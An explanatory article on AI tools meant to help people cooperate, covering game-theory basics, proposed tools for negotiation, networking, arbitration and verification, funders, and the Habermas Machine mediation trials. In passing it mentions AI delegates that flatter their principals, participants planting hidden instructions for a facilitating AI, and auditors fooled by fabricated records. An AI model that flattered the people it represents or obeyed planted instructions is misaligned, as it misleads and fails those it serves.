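# AI tools for helping people cooperate and solve coordination problems

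## Why do people fail to cooperate when all would gain from it?

A cooperation problem arises when people would all do better by acting together but have reasons not to or face obstacles. Four flatmates all want a clean kitchen, but each waits for another to start. Fishing fleets empty a sea that would have fed them all for longer if each had taken less. Every government would gain from early warning of a new disease, but the one with the first cases may hesitate to report them. Social scientists and biologists have studied such failures for decades, and AI researchers have more recently proposed software to mediate, negotiate, collect views, design rules or check that people keep their agreements. How a tool could help depends on why cooperation failed, and there are several quite different causes.

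The mildest case is pure coordination, where people only need to choose the same option and hardly care which. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone does it. Most situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses driving to illustrate both cases, since drivers must agree on a side and then keep to it even when crossing the line would let one of them overtake. A sign at the border is enough to settle which side to use, but it doesn't stop an impatient driver from crossing the line.

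### Two rivals and a race

Suppose two rival firms are each developing a powerful, risky technology. Each can either restrain itself and take time over safety, or race. In the table, the first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. They miss out on 4 in joint gains (the total benefit an agreement brings the parties, compared with no agreement or a worse one).

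People can fail to cooperate because each does better by defecting, whatever the others do, even though all would gain from cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of the payoffs alone: exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats being exploited. The encyclopedia also gives an everyday example. Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one, and either would happily have two. If each must decide alone whether to hand over a cap, each does better by keeping it, so both are left with the wrong colour even though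 neither wishes the other harm. Ordinary trade has this structure until something, such as a shop counter or a court, makes the two halves of the exchange happen together.

The calculation changes if the firms may meet again. Suppose each firm shows restraint until the other races, and from then on always races. A firm that races first gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If d is the chance of a further round after each one, restraint is worth 3/(1 − d) and racing first is worth 4 + d/(1 − d), so restraint is worth at least as much whenever d is at least one third. This is encouraging for neighbours and trading partners, but less so for a race that somebody wins once and for all, since there may be no later rounds in which to retaliate.

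If the firms again play a single round, but a lone racer is fined 2, racing alone yields 4 − 2 = 2. This is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so a firm that expects restraint will restrain. But a firm that expects racing will still race, because 1 is more than 0. Joint restraint and joint racing are now both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases hares goes hungry.

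The obstacle to cooperation is now distrust of the rival rather than the temptation to race. If a firm thinks its rival will restrain itself with probability p, it expects 3p from restraining and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should restrain only if p is above one half. With a fine of c, the break-even probability is 1/c. A firm therefore needs 80 per cent confidence in its rival to break even when the fine is 1.25, but only about 33 per cent when the fine is 3. A fine below 1 leaves the prisoner's dilemma in place. Once the fine is above 1, a tool that strengthens enforcement reduces the need for reassurance, and vice versa.

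People often disagree about which of these games real rivals are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual case for racing to build artificial general intelligence as a prisoner's dilemma, then rejects it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence is so dangerous to the racers that it is better seen as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. The answer may depend on how large the danger is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety, and at high risk, keeping to that pace is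 the only equilibrium. The model describes two idealised firms and does not show which range real firms are in.

### Many contributors, and one price

Larger groups face a version of the same problem, which experimenters study with the public-goods game. Four players hold 10 units each and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whatever each gave. If everyone gives everything, 40 becomes 80 and each player ends with 20. If one player keeps her 10 while the others give all of theirs, 30 becomes 60, everyone receives 15, and the free rider ends with 25. Each unit given produces two units for the group but returns only half a unit to the giver, so each player does better by keeping her own units. If all four keep theirs, each ends with 10 instead of 20.

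In Germany, for example, households owe a fee for public television, but *Preschoolers are sensitive to free riding in a public goods game* points out that people who do not pay can watch too.

Real players give more than self-interest predicts, at least at first. *Economic Games*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a common pattern in which people begin by giving, but free riding takes over after several rounds. *Justine Effect* reports an experiment in which average giving fell from 10.98 Czech crowns in the first round to 2.98 in the sixth. When players could penalise one another, it started at about the same level and rose to 12.38. The decline may be partly because many people will give if others do. *The determinants of trust*, which drew on representative samples in six OECD countries, used nearly the game above (four players, 10 units, a multiplier of 1.6) and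 also asked participants what they would give at each possible average contribution by the others. People who would give more as that average rises are conditional cooperators. For them the game is closer to a stag hunt, and learning that others are holding back is enough to make them stop giving.

However, penalties can increase cooperation and still leave people worse off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 variants of the game with 7,100 participants recruited online. The option to punish raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what players held, but it lowered group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is the result if nobody gives and 1 is the result if everybody does. A second wave of experiments found a smaller drop, from 0.72 to 0.68, which chance could just about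 explain. The effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43 per cent under some rules to a loss of 44 per cent under others. Anyone who judges a tool by how much people contribute could therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

Cooperation can also fail in bargaining, where both sides want a deal but disagree over which one. Suppose Ada will sell her bicycle for anything above 100, and Ben will pay up to 160. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, with a combined gain of 60. But Ben gets 50 of that gain at a price of 110, and Ada gets 50 at 150, so each has a reason to bluff. If Ada insists she cannot go below 150, Ben insists he cannot go above 110, and neither gives in, there is no sale. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve, has the same structure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues,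 2020) gives a version in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1.5 and the swerver gets 0.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. Talking may not help, since a driver who hears "I'm not turning" can pretend not to have heard.

### Five obstacles, and what a tool could change

Most of these failures result from one or more of five obstacles: unknown preferences, difficult communication, promises that cannot be believed, conduct that cannot be checked, and bad rules. Dafoe and colleagues use four headings (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions). Checking conduct needs its own heading because even a heavy fine does little to make a promise credible if nobody can tell who broke it.

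People who want the same thing can still fail to cooperate if they don't know each other's preferences. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing what to work on. The first strictly prefers a particular problem and would like company, while the second would take either problem as long as they work together. If the second doesn't know what the first wants, she may pick the wrong problem, leaving both worse off. A tool could privately ask each of them what they want, in ordinary language, and point out the match. Ada and Ben are harder to help because they have reasons to misstate what they would accept, and there are proven limits to what any go-between can learn from people in that position.

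Communication takes time and attention, and sometimes people have no way to communicate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages between Washington and Moscow could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments set up a hotline afterwards. In an experiment that UCLA describes, Tao Gao and Zhen Li had pairs of players who could not communicate send troops across a grid. Players often mistook defensive moves for attacks and escalated. When the researchers coloured the two halves of the grid differently, which did not affect the rewards, players treated the line as a border and fought less. A tool could translate, carry messages quickly or summarise what thousands of people have said. It might also suggest a visible boundary like the one in the experiment. Easier communication helps most where interests overlap. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm would still gain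 by racing, however much the two talked.

Neither firm can make a promise the other will believe. Dafoe and colleagues show that the dilemma disappears if one side can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does. Contracts do this where courts work. A tool could draft such conditional promises, or hold a deposit of 2 from each firm and return it unless that firm races alone, which amounts to the same fine that produced the stag hunt. Disapproval alone is a weak substitute. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports that, over 40 rounds of a public-goods game, contributions kept rising when players could impose costs on one another but rose only temporarily when they could only express disapproval.

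But a deposit is useless if firms can't see each other racing. Fudenberg and Koh add secrecy to their model by keeping each firm's new capabilities hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual restraint harder. Firms could open their records to each other, but this may expose trade secrets. Confidential verification would avoid some of that exposure. A tool would check a firm's claim against its private data and release only the conclusion, so the rival would learn only whether the firm is within the limit. Both firms would have to trust the tool with the data.

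Finally, bad rules can prevent cooperation even among people who understand each other perfectly. Diners who agree to split the bill equally each order the expensive dish, since the others will pay most of the difference, and they all end up with a meal none of them would have bought alone. Separate bills solve this problem. Economists use the term "mechanism" for a set of rules that determine what people may do and what each receives as a result. A tool could search for better mechanisms or test them in simulation before anyone has to live under them. The search is difficult because details matter. In experiments by Alsobay and colleagues, the same power to punish helped or hurt depending on details of the game, and whether players could chat predicted its effect better than any other feature. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less conclusive. *Testing evolutionary theories of human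 cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment* (Foster, Postma and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of borrowers who are jointly liable for a loan. Measures related to punishment had the strongest positive association with repayment, but results differed widely between studies, and an association cannot show that the threat of punishment made people pay.

A tool that removes any of these obstacles will still achieve nothing if there are no joint gains. This is the case in pure conflict, where whatever one side wins the other loses. Dafoe and colleagues think such situations are rare. They point to the 144 distinct games that arise when two players with two options each rank the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. But people can have some common interest and still have no deal worth making. If Ben will pay at most 90 for a bicycle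 that Ada will not sell for less than 100, no price suits them both, and the best a tool can do is help them find that out quickly.

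## What would AI tools for cooperation do, and who proposes them?

AI researchers have given a lot of attention to pure conflict, though it may be rare in life. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort the papers about situations with several agents that different fields cite. In machine learning, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of those citations were to papers on pure conflict, such as chess, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Their paper, written for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020, urged AI researchers to work on cooperation too, and called the new field Cooperative AI.

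Dafoe and colleagues use a pandemic to illustrate the four capabilities that AI might improve. Governments have to understand one another well enough to divide the cost of vaccines and disease surveillance, even though they differ in expected harm and ability to pay. They have to communicate reliably about sensitive matters such as a new outbreak. They have to honor their commitments to share supplies during a crisis, when every government is under pressure to keep what it has. And somebody has to build competent global institutions that countries accept as legitimate. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to show how much was at stake, and did not expect the field to take on such problems straight away.

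Some of the help would come from tools, such as translation software, reputation systems and platforms for group decisions, and some from AI agents acting for people. Researchers can try to help one participant or the whole group. A program that coaches Ben to bargain over Ada's bicycle helps Ben, whereas a better-designed marketplace could help every buyer and seller. AI alignment researchers try to make a machine do what its user wants, while cooperative AI researchers take people's basic preferences as given and look for ways that several people who want different things can all do better.

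### What one funder counts as a cooperation tool

The Cooperative AI Foundation is a charity that funds research in the field. Its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* describes a grant area for tools that help groups of people make decisions, negotiate, resolve conflicts or design institutions. An application qualifies only if the AI acts directly on the group's mixed motives, meaning interests that partly align and partly conflict. If two countries share a river, for example, software that searches for a division of the water both would accept would qualify, but software that summarises flood reports for both governments would not, even if it saved officials weeks of reading. The foundation says that most uses of machine learning fall outside the area, including text summarisation, image analysis, general data analysis and most chatbots.

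This is stricter than the 2020 paper, which counted translation as a tool for cooperation. It is also hard to apply to borderline cases. If a program summarises a quarrel so fairly that both sides sign the summary, it has arguably acted on the conflict. Some AI mediators work roughly this way.

The foundation also wants the work to matter for high-stakes problems, such as climate change, armed conflict, large democratic systems and policymaking, and the design of institutions for a society in which AI agents are widespread. It does not expect to fund work on social media, self-driving cars, or the efficiency of markets and companies, unless researchers use one of these to test an idea that should hold in more important settings. (Self-driving cars were the first extended example in the 2020 paper.) It warns applicants in healthcare and agriculture to read the scope carefully, and it is very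 unlikely to fund anything a company would build anyway.

Applicants should say what they count as a beneficial outcome, and the foundation suggests comparing results with a human baseline where possible. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a tool has helped. For example, an AI mediator that settles 60 of 100 disputes is an improvement if human mediators would settle 40, but not if they would settle 80.

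### Tools for reaching a deal

*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026), from Forethought, gives the most detailed list of possible tools. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A March 2025 essay, listed in Forethought's *Our research*, had already named coordination tools as a key application. The 2026 list has six tools, roughly in order of how achievable they are with present technology, based on Forethought's estimates rather than test results.

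Fast facilitation, the first on the list, would reduce the time and effort of communicating in groups of 3 to 300 people. The system reads the background to a decision, interviews each member briefly in private, and maps where they agree and disagree. It works out whose views are most likely to change that map and asks key members to check a summary. Then it proposes statements or next steps and revises them until as many members as possible can accept one. Members answer in their own time instead of in a meeting.

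Forethought considers this fairly feasible. The Habermas Machine, a research system from 2024, already drafts group statements (texts meant to express what a group's members can jointly endorse), and facilitation services such as Chord exist. Forethought is less sure that current models can accurately map any argument while it is happening. A tool would also have to work better than ordinary meetings, and keep working when members lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers.

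Automated negotiation is meant for cases where people don't know each other's preferences, including preferences they have reasons to hide. Each person or organisation (the principal) is represented by an AI agent (the delegate). The delegate reads the relevant documents, asks its principal about anything important that is still unclear, and talks to the other delegate through a neutral mediator. Delegates may tell the mediator secrets, which it must not pass on. For example, Ada's and Ben's delegates could tell it their limits for the bicycle, 100 and 160, and the mediator could propose 130 without revealing either limit.

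But if the mediator always splits the difference, Ada does better by claiming her limit is 140, which moves the price to 150. Forethought accepts that no design can entirely remove the temptation to bluff without giving up many good deals. It hopes for a design in which bluffing rarely helps, or in which people can't easily tell when it would.

People could try automated negotiation now on small matters, such as setting an office thermostat. High-stakes deals need a level of security that Forethought says is not possible today. They also need AI delegates that serve the real interests of the people they represent instead of telling them what they want to hear, which nobody has fully solved. Forethought suggests that a delegate could learn what a person wants through an interview or, with permission, by reading their email, browsing history and social media posts. The same person might use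 separate delegates for separate jobs, and a coalition could have its own.

### Finding someone to deal with

People can't negotiate with each other if they don't know the others exist. Suppose a landlord owes 1,000 each to thirty tenants in different buildings, and a lawyer would take the case for 6,000. No tenant would pay 6,000 to recover 1,000, but all thirty could pay 200 each and keep 800. If they don't know about one another, they can't split the fee, so no one hires the lawyer. Advertising, networking and blogging help some people in this position find each other, but they work slowly and miss many others.

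Forethought proposes background networking, in which software continually looks for useful connections without waiting for a request. A tenant could tell the software what she wants, or she could connect her email, social media accounts and chatbot history and let an AI infer it, perhaps with a short interview about the points that remain least certain. The AI then builds a private profile of what she wants and can offer. The software searches a registry of such profiles for her, revealing only enough about a possible match to show whether it is worth exploring. If the match looks promising, the software notifies the people involved or passes it to another tool, such as a negotiation delegate, to take the first steps. Both individuals and existing groups could sign up.

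The profiles are useful because they record what people really want, which also makes them dangerous. If the landlord can search the registry, he may learn which tenants are likely to sue before they have found one another. Forethought worries about surveillance, harassment and exploitation, including by large companies and states. Making the profiles completely private would protect the tenants, but it would also let landlords use the same registry to find one another and fix rents without the regulator seeing. That would be collusion, meaning cooperation within a group at the expense of people outside it. Criminals could use the registry in the same way.

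Forethought suggests a filter that determines who can see which data, but it does not explain how the filter would distinguish a tenants' group from a cartel, and says it is unsure how to approach the problem. It wants people to work on privacy early because it expects somebody to build this technology anyway, probably with too little care. In the tool's favour, large, scattered groups such as the tenants may have more to gain from it than small cliques with clear interests, whose members often find one another easily already.

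The technology seems feasible with current systems. A large version would need an index and a registry, and designers would have to choose between a central system and a more portable decentralised one. Forethought also thinks people would pay for it, much as they pay brokers. The early stages are harder, because a registry with ten people in it will produce few matches. Forethought suggests starting with one community, or with recruiters and others who already make introductions for a living.

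It is also hard to charge people for finding them a group that does not exist yet. Forethought points to the dominant assurance contract as a model. The organiser goes ahead only if enough people sign up, and otherwise pays a bonus to those who did.

### Keeping a deal

Cheap arbitration would make promises easier to believe. Two people might not sign a contract worth 5,000 if a dispute over it could cost 10,000 to settle. In Forethought's design, they agree in advance to accept the decision of an AI arbitrator and confirm that it has understood the contract. If they have a dispute, the arbitrator gathers documents and messages, interviews both of them, considers the case from several viewpoints and explains its decision. Money held in escrow can then move automatically. Either side can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one to involve people, and can go to court as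 a last resort.

Forethought says current models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but may lack the judgement for high-stakes cases. They also have difficulty when the two sides submit conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. Disputes that took place entirely online would be a sensible place to start because they avoid some of that problem. Even a neutral system would need time to earn people's trust, and courts would have to recognise its decisions unless the contract was self-enforcing.

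Citizens often cannot check what public institutions tell them. Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office's Horizon IT scandal, in which hundreds of people were wrongfully prosecuted. It proposes a tool for "structured transparency", an AI that would compare an institution's internal records with its public statements and flag contradictions to human investigators, without publishing the records. Forethought says such a tool could be decently reliable today, but false alarms across huge amounts of data could damage innocent people's reputations. An oversight body could use the tool now on records it already has. Continuous access to new records might require legislation, and the institutions may resist it.

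Confidential verification is the last and most technically demanding tool on the list. It deals with conduct that the parties to an agreement cannot check. A company could hire an AI auditor to confirm that its products were ethically sourced without exposing its suppliers. The auditor would examine the private data, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its conclusion and how good its access had been. The operator would then delete the data. The most useful versions must be very reliable, since a dishonest company could tamper with its records or even build a fake environment for the auditor to inspect. Forethought suggests starting with legal and financial audits.

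To address bad rules, Forethought proposes a supporting technology called charter tech, which would predict how a constitution or company charter is likely to work in practice and where somebody could abuse it.

### Who pays for the work

Forethought expects commercial incentives to lead businesses to adopt tools for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking. It is less confident that governments and diplomats will adopt them, because they respond less to such incentives. Structured transparency and confidential verification may need large upfront investments, while their benefits are widely spread, so Forethought sees a role for charities and public money. These systems could also be expensive to run, in which case wealthy users would benefit first.

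However, much of the charitable and public money announced so far is for making AI agents cooperate safely. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* gave high priority to evaluating what AI systems can do and tend to do. A list of the foundation's grants, last updated in December 2024, has twelve entries, most of them about how AI agents behave. The grant closest to human cooperation is $233,264 to Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, who is studying how to combine many people's preferences into one policy for an AI system to follow. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) is entirely about the risks of large numbers of interacting agents.

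ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a bigger budget and focuses more on agents that act for people. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8m programme to help these agents deal with one another securely while respecting their users' preferences. Awards range from £100,000 to £3m per team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026.

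*Scaling Trust* (2026), ARIA's programme thesis, gives the example of a delivery vehicle's agent that would pay residents' agents a small pollution fee to enter their street. At present nobody would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution, so the council either closes the street or lets everyone through. ARIA leaves it to industry to make agents faithful to their users, and argues that work on coordination can start even with "misaligned" agents. Forethought counts making agents faithful among the hard parts of automated negotiation. ARIA may be right that researchers can study the two problems separately, but a resident needs both solved, because a secure contract won't help her if her agent accepts too low a fee.

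ARIA's *Scaling Trust* will have a testing ground called the Arena, where AI agents will run organisations in a small physical economy. Its web page says the Arena will open in early 2027, later than the original target of the third quarter of 2026. ARIA had also been exploring ways to find out what people value and negotiate difficult trade-offs, under the heading Collective Flourishing. In August 2026 it moved that work into the same broad area as *Scaling Trust*.

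Smaller programmes deal more directly with human groups. The Future of Life Foundation ran a 12-week fellowship in 2025 for people building AI tools for coordination and better reasoning, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. In its *Request for Proposals*, the Foresight Institute invites projects that help people negotiate, resolve conflicts and form shared preferences.

### From proposals to products

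In October 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published the findings of a retreat on how to bring such tools into government. Participants recommended starting with low-stakes uses and moving to higher stakes as the tools matured and won support. They suggested pilots in places such as California, Taiwan and Estonia. They wanted reliable ways to learn what the public wants, but warned against treating preferences as fixed, because people can change their minds in a good discussion. This is a problem for any AI delegate that builds a profile of whoever it represents and then bargains from that profile. Participants also discussed risks, including biased training data, malicious or fanatical users, and the tools' effect on the survival of authoritarian regimes.

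A few tools are already in use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), a report on a workshop in Seoul that July, describes how Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, uses a chatbot to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies. If enough citizens support a draft, it becomes an official proposal that the party's lawmakers may submit to the legislature. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. In Seoul, organisers of a citizens' assembly on climate policy used AI to sort opinions submitted online and summarise them for its fifty members.

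Other tools are at an earlier stage. Habermolt, from Singapore, builds an agent that argues for its user in online debates, and the user can read and correct what it said. People use it, and the campaigning site Change.org has hired its developers. The Habermas Machine is a research system. ARIA's street of bargaining agents is still a proposal, as are background networking, structured transparency and confidential verification in the forms that Forethought describes.

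Even Team Mirai mostly avoids the mixed-motive problems that the foundation wants to fund. Many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as one to extend HPV vaccination to men. Team Mirai takes no position on divisive issues, but puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. At the end of the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and cooperation. They agreed most widely with a prediction that most of today's tools will fail when they face real political incentives. A poll at one workshop cannot show that this will happen, but the voters included people who build the tools.

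## Can an AI mediator help a divided group agree?

A team led by Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who, in their summary, held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Its trials were large and give a fairly detailed picture of what an AI mediator can do for people who disagree, although no real decision depended on the discussions it mediated.

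The machine imitates caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each person privately and then proposes something they might all accept. Group members never talk to one another.

### From five opinions to one statement

Suppose five people disagree about whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private. A language model takes all five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16, based only on that member's written opinion. A social choice rule (a fixed procedure that turns individual rankings or votes into a collective result) then combines the five predicted rankings to select one statement.

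The machine repeats this several times and gives the members the winning drafts to rank themselves. The same rule then picks the group's favourite from these real rankings. Each member writes a private critique of the favourite, and the machine uses the critiques to produce revised drafts in the same way. The members rank those too, then choose between the best original draft and the best revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

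Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model, that the developers trained further on data from earlier rounds. They trained the larger one on statements that participants had rated highly and the smaller one on participants' rankings. They split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four statements gave six comparisons. The smaller model gives each statement a score for each person. If two statements score r and s, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r − s)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point means about 73 per cent.

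Suppose five members vote on three drafts. Draft A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would start with local elections, and C would keep it at 18 but teach more politics in schools. Two members rank them A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. A and B tie on first places, with two each. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. B wins because it beats A by 3 to 2, with the support of the member who put C first, and beats C by 4 to 1.

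Comparing drafts in pairs also keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. A language model is likely to produce near-copies when it writes 16 drafts on one subject. Suppose it writes a second version of B, and B's two supporters split between the versions. If only first places counted, A would now win with two votes, against one for each version of B. In the pairwise contests, each version of B still beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1, so one of the versions of B wins.

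However, the votes in the machine's election are guesses. Suppose the smaller model wrongly predicts that the fifth member prefers A to B, and so ranks the drafts C, A, B for that member. A now beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 4 to 1, and C beats A by 3 to 2, forming a cycle. The Schulze method resolves cycles by rating each chain of wins by its narrowest win. A beats B directly with 3 votes. B beats C with 4 votes and C beats A with 3, so the chain from B to A also rates 3. One wrong guess about one member has turned B's clear victory into a tie with A.

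Such mistakes may affect some members more than others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), compares a poor prediction to a confusing ballot paper. The model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Showing members the predictions and letting them correct errors would help. Members' own votes already protect them somewhat, but they can vote only on drafts that survived the simulated election.

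### How it compared with human mediators

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but the researchers trained them to write group statements and offered a bonus, worth up to about half their basic pay, for statements that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the human and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

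The machine's lead over amateurs is modest. Its statements were also longer, with an average of 126 words against 105, and length tends to raise ratings. Members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

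It is hard to say how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. The comparison left out the critique stage, which proved to be one of the machine's strengths, but a professional would normally do much more than read some paragraphs and write another. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Its developers think speed matters more than any advantage in writing quality, because it could make mediation cheap enough to use widely, perhaps with far larger groups.

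Members' critiques improved the statements. Across three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. People might favour a text just because they have worked on it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but one version of the machine did not receive them. Members ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that did not.

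Tessler, Evans and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which of them mattered, a method called ablation. They reported that the simulated election, which chose among the drafts, contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. It helped more than training the model that wrote the drafts. The specially trained system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only written instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model could do with good instructions.

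### Did the groups become less divided?

People can like a statement without changing their minds, so Tessler and colleagues also asked participants their position on each question before and after. They measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split 3 to 2 scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, a group split 4 to 1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

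On average, agreement rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so one such change in every five discussions would produce the average rise if nobody moved the other way. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Asked directly, people reported moving closer to the group in 30 per cent of rounds and not changing at all in 60 per cent.

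In a control experiment, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator or group statements, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that learning what others think is not enough to bring people closer together. But the control groups did not hold a conversation, so the experiment does not show that the machine works better than talking. It is also unclear whether the effect is due to AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in a similar way when people preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that any well-liked statement might have the same effect.

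A mediator could also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. To check whether this happened, the researchers used another language model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated how far each statement leaned towards each side. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, these weights put the first statement at 0.42 and the revised one at 0.28, a little nearer the middle.

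The minority had extra influence on the wording, but people's opinions on the whole drifted towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A position on a line is also a crude summary of a text. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue, which an average of the original opinions would not capture.

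Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, so the team repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. This group met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. They liked the statements about as much as earlier participants had, and their agreement rose in the same way. The team called this exercise a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert witnesses. The machine does not check facts either, so a group of misinformed people could endorse an inaccurate statement.

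Every group in the assembly discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. The developers, Tessler and colleagues, read the shifts as a sign that people were reasoning their way to shared conclusions. But all the groups had the same mediator, and a slanted mediator could also have caused the shifts. The developers checked whether groups whose statements leaned one way also moved that way, and found no clear link. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would not detect a slant that affected every group equally.

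### Is it deliberation?

Some political theorists doubt that people who use the machine are deliberating at all. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the statistics but argues that the underlying idea of deliberation is too simple.

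*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) gives a detailed version of the objection. Participants write twice and judge the machine's drafts twice, always alone. They may reconsider their opinions, but they never have to defend them to someone who can reply. In the tradition of deliberative democracy, collective decisions are legitimate because free and equal citizens have justified them to one another, and people work out what they want partly by arguing about it. The machine instead searches for wording that most participants will accept, given what they already want.

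Palomo Hernández also thinks the developers have misread Habermas. People who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, since otherwise they are only trying to get their way. But they don't have to reach it, and whatever they decide should remain open to challenge. A discussion may have been good even if it ends with both sides recognising that their positions cannot be reconciled, but according to Palomo Hernández, the machine would count it as a failure.

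His objection to how the agenda was set is weaker. A language model proposed the questions, and the developers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, but he concedes that a group could use the machine on its own questions.

He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, because it adds up predicted approval and picks the statement with the highest total. His evidence comes from a 2022 predecessor. The later system combines rankings, which can give a different result. Suppose five members score three drafts out of 10. Two give A 10, B 5 and C 0, two give A 4, B 6 and C 5, and the fifth gives A 4, B 5 and C 6. A has the highest total, 32 points to B's 27, but B wins under the Schulze method because three of the five prefer it to A. With rankings, A's supporters also gain nothing by exaggerating how much they like it.

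In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the argument beyond this one machine and criticise the widespread belief that technology can improve deliberative democracy. Part of the concern, which Palomo Hernández explains in his own article, is that the machine deals only with individuals and leaves out the organised groups that connect a small discussion to the wider public.

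In the developers' 2026 paper, first presented in April 2025, Tessler, Evans and colleagues take up several of the issues these critics raise, but they do not answer the critics directly or discuss them by name. They use "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group statement could therefore report that the members agree on one point and disagree on another, which would at least narrow what they still have to argue about. The researchers also say the machine's statements are proposals that people should be free to criticise and reject, and that a vote or a negotiation might follow.

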